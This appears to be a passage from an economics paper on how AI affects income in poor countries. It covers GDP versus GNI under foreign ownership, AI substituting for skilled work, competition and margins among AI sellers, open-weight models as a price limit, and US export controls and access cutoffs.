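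The foreign owner can also remove most of that extra GDP from the national accounts by charging its own local subsidiary for the use of the model. If it charges $5 billion, the fee counts as an import and GDP drops to $105 billion, but GNI stays at $104.6 billion. GNI is therefore a much better guide than GDP to what a country gains from AI.

The last row overstates the benefit of local ownership, because neither GDP nor GNI subtracts wear and tear. If chips worth $3 billion wear out each year and the country has to import new ones, its residents are left with $107 billion after replacing them.

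If the foreign seller raises its bill from $6 billion to $8 billion for the same service, residents are $2 billion poorer, but real GDP doesn't change because statisticians calculate it at constant prices. A country could therefore report steady growth from AI while the seller took more of the gain every year. GDP can also understate the gains from AI when the service is free. Someone in Lagos who uses a free chatbot to understand a contract pays no rent to anyone, and the benefit hardly appears in GDP.

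Projections that leave out foreign ownership, such as the IMF's, are therefore likely to overstate how much a poor country's income rises for a given rise in output. The error is small while these countries spend little on AI, but it grows with AI use, which they are widely advised to encourage.

### AI is not a machine for one kind of worker

Acemoglu and Zilibotti assume that each machine serves one skill group, which doesn't fit a general AI model that both groups can use. Their equations also fix σ at 2, but AI's capabilities change with every release. Korinek and Vipra (2024) report in *Concentrating Intelligence* that OpenAI updated GPT-4 seven times in less than 20 months.

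It makes more sense to treat AI as an extra input that does some of a skilled worker's tasks. Suppose a skilled job consists of tasks in fixed proportions, and AI does a share m of the work at no cost. Each professional then needs a fraction 1−m of the old time per case and can handle 1/(1−m) times as many cases. The table applies this to the two-country example.

| Share of the skilled job that AI does | Income ratio, North to South |
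|---|---|
| None | 1.80 |
| 50% | 2.16 |
| 80% | 2.68 |
| 90% | 3.09 |
| All of it | 1.00 |

As long as professionals still do some of the tasks, every improvement in AI helps the country with more professionals, and the gap widens. Once AI does every task, a shortage of professionals no longer matters. In the last row, both countries use five units of free AI per person and the former professionals do other work, so the two countries no longer differ. A single σ can't describe this, because AI and professionals go from strict complements to perfect substitutes as the technology steadily improves.

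A real economy has thousands of jobs, and AI will fully automate some of them years before others, so there is no reason to expect a sudden jump. But the example shows why a better model could widen the gap between countries for a while, even if a much better one would close it. The assumption of fixed proportions exaggerates this effect, because a clinic without a specialist can often skip a task or do it badly.

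The law may also reserve the last task for a person. Korinek and Vipra see no strong economic reason to exempt AI from professional licensing or liability. That is reasonable where doctors are plentiful. But in a country with three doctors per 10,000 people, a rule that a doctor must approve every diagnosis would limit diagnoses to the number doctors could approve, however good AI became, and the country would stay in the part of the table where the gap grows. Without the rule, a bad tool could harm patients whom nobody else examines, so a health ministry would need good local tests before dropping the rule.

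### How hard the sellers compete

In growth models, firms usually buy machines at a competitive price, as they do robots in the model by Alonso and colleagues. If AI sellers also charge competitive prices, most of the gains go to users, and it matters much less that the sellers are foreign.

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen fast. Korinek and Vipra report that the cost of producing the same amount of text with OpenAI's GPT-4 series fell by 92 percent in less than 20 months, or at least 78 percent a year. Stanford University's AI Index found an even steeper fall in the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024.

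The cost of work has fallen by less than these figures imply, because agents use far more text than chatbots. At GPT-4o's 2024 price of $10 per million tokens, a 500-token reply cost half a cent, while an agent that used five million tokens on a day's programming would cost $50. That is far less than an American programmer's daily pay but more than many programmers in poor countries earn in a day.

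Competition caused much of the fall in prices. In September 2023, GPT-4 had a clear lead over every other model. By November 2024, models from 16 developers were better than the original GPT-4. Users comparing answers preferred the top model to the fourth-ranked one only 58 percent of the time. When products are that similar, each seller can win customers by charging slightly less than its rivals, which pushes prices down until they barely cover running costs. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to it.

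A small number of sellers does not contradict this. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold services based on OpenAI's models, received 69 percent of spending on generative AI, and Google received 7 percent. Anthropic's share was too small to be listed separately. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion, more than five times the estimated size of the whole market in 2023 (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). OpenAI's early share did not keep rivals out. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the AI supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's general argument that a firm may have a large share because it is efficient, so concentration alone does not prove market power.

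Profit margins are more informative, and Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing makes some of them public. The company's revenue has quickly outgrown its spending on computing power, its largest cost. In late 2025 it took in less than 70 cents for every dollar of that spending. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that by the second quarter of 2026 it took in $2.08, on revenue of $11.6 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the cost for the first half of the year, which implies about $1.40 in the first quarter.

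Anthropic had an adjusted operating margin of 10 percent in the first half of 2026 and 11 percent in the third quarter. These figures leave out employees' share awards and some other items, so the true margin is lower. A secure monopolist would earn more, although a company that is spending heavily on its next models can have a low margin now and a high one later.

Customers can pay rent even when the developer's margin is low, because part of the computing bill is profit for other firms. Korinek and Vipra contrast the fierce competition between models with the market for chips, where one estimate gave Nvidia 98 percent of sales of graphics processors for data centres in early 2024. When a customer in Nairobi pays $100 for AI, $48 goes on computing power at Anthropic's second-quarter ratio. If 60 percent of that pays for chips, and the chip designer keeps 70 percent of the price after production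 costs, the designer receives about $20, twice what the model developer earns at a 10 percent margin. Google, Amazon and Microsoft are developing their own chips, which should eventually reduce the designer's share, but all three, like Nvidia, are American.

### When competition lasts

Korinek and Vipra compare AI with early internet platforms. Many firms entered those markets and lost money for years, most gave up, and the few survivors earned monopoly profits. The same could happen in AI if developing a frontier model becomes too expensive for most companies.

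Suppose a frontier model costs $1 billion to develop, and customers' payments leave the industry $10 billion a year after running costs. Ten developers can then cover their costs. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing power for frontier training has roughly tripled each year. If development costs rose at that rate while the $10 billion only doubled each year, after two years each developer would need about $9.5 billion, and the industry's $40 billion would support only four. If demand grew as fast as costs, all ten could stay. Slow demand growth has not been the problem lately, since Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier.

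Some of the forces that created the internet monopolies are weaker in AI. People join a social network because their friends are on it, whereas a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else signs up. Developers learn from users' conversations, but those conversations aren't the main source of improvement in their models.

One such force is specific to AI, because a developer with the best model can use it to build the next one. When Korinek and Vipra wrote, AI produced more than a quarter of the new code at Google, and by late 2026 it was writing most of the code at the leading developers. If this lets the leader keep widening its lead, competition will end sooner than one would expect from current prices.

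Long contracts for computing power could also reduce the number of firms selling AI. Tully reports that Anthropic has signed contracts worth $630 billion and can't cancel 70 percent of that amount. Few companies could make commitments that large. In the short run, though, such contracts can help customers. A developer that has to pay for its servers whether or not anyone uses them will accept a low price from a school in Ghana, as long as its American customers don't demand the same discount.

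Sellers can also profit from customers who can't easily leave. Suppose a bank pays $10,000 a year for AI and would have to spend $3,000 rebuilding and testing its software to switch suppliers. If it plans two years ahead, its current supplier can charge up to $1,500 a year more than a rival for an equally good service. Korinek and Vipra suggest common technical standards to make switching cheaper, and services that offer several developers' models for one subscription.

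So far, customers seem willing to switch providers. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz considers slow for the company. He partly attributes this to users who disliked some of its new models and were impressed by OpenAI's. Large firms that have connected AI agents to their records will probably switch less readily than people with a chatbot subscription.

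### Open-weight models as a limit on prices

Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone can download and run the models. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta gave away its Llama models partly because it was late to the market and earned its money from advertising. In November 2024 the best Llama model was already close to the best closed model. On the scores they report, users would have preferred the closed model about 60 percent of the time. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and some months behind the leading American ones.

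An open-weight model limits what other sellers can charge, even to customers who never use it:

highest price = value of the frontier model − value of the open model + cost of running the open model

Suppose the best model is worth $100 a month to an accountant in Dhaka, and an open-weight model is worth $80 and costs $10 to run. The accountant won't pay more than $30 for the best model, because at any higher price the open one is the better deal. For routine translation, where the open model is just as good, the seller can charge no more than the $10 running cost. For a new ability that no open model has, the seller could charge close to $100.

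In the two-country example, AI that does skilled work narrowed the income gap only if its price stayed below 43 percent of what an additional unit was worth to the South. The accountant's $30 is below that threshold. The limit on prices depends on how far open models lag behind, and there may be almost no limit in the months after a breakthrough.

Open weights don't remove every rent. Someone still has to buy or hire the chips, and in a country with unreliable electricity it may be cheaper to pay for access to a closed model hosted abroad. New open models also depend on companies having a reason to give them away. A developer that catches up with the leaders has less reason to, because it could sell its model instead.

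Regulating prices might do poor countries more harm than good. Korinek and Vipra suggest that governments could one day treat AI like electricity and require sellers to serve everyone on fair terms, which would protect customers from exclusion. But a strict equal-price rule would prevent discounts like OpenAI's cheap Indian subscription, and developers would probably choose a price that suits Americans. American utility law partly avoids this problem because it requires equal prices only for similar customers.

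### Who can lose access

A foreign government can cut off access to AI sold as a service, a risk that factory owners in the older economic models don't face with their machines. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered a block on foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, within days of their release. Officials had reportedly found ways to get around the models' safeguards (Chow 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began to return the next day (Stanciuc 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

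The block lasted less than three weeks and affected two very new models, so it probably did very little direct damage to poor countries. But it showed that one government can withdraw a technology from the rest of the world almost overnight.

Developers restrict access as well. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in China or Russia. Anthropic offers the Mythos version of its best model, which has weaker safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, only to organisations that apply for it. OpenAI gave a few companies, including the bank Morgan Stanley, early access to GPT-4. Restricting a model that could help someone make a weapon is sensible, but a well-known American hospital can get approval more easily than a laboratory in Kampala that the developer has never heard of.

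The United States also controls the chips. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule to stop companies from getting round export controls by renting chips in third countries (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

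The embargoed group includes some of the poorest countries, such as Somalia and South Sudan. No company there is likely to rent 760 advanced chips, so the rule will hardly affect them directly, but it could raise the price they pay for AI. Chinese developers make the best open-weight models, and renting chips abroad is one way for them to train new ones. If the rule slowed them down enough that the open model was worth only $60 to the accountant in Dhaka instead of $80, the seller of the best model could charge $50 instead of $30, and AI would no longer pass the 43 percent test.

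The rule also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the US government fears that buyers there will pass them on. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. An American company can therefore build a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company. This pushes a country from local towards foreign ownership, which in the accounts above lowers GNI from $110 billion to $104.6 billion and leaves GDP unchanged.

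American policy has also changed direction repeatedly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for chips, with controls on the parameters of some models. The Trump administration stopped enforcing it four months later. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. The November rule tightened controls again but formally removed most of the 2025 system, including the controls on model parameters. A company planning a data centre in Brazil can't know which rules will apply when the centre opens.

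This uncertainty makes it riskier to reorganise a business around AI, which usually brings the largest gains. Suppose a chain of clinics with revenue of $1 million a year saves $60,000 a year by using a foreign model to read scans instead of employing specialists. If it lost access to the model for 18 days, about as long as the June block, and had to close, it would lose $49,000 of revenue. Such an interruption would cost it about a sixth of its savings if it happened every five years, and most of them if it happened every year. A downloaded open-weight model is cheap insurance because no government or developer can switch it off, though it might read the scans less accurately.
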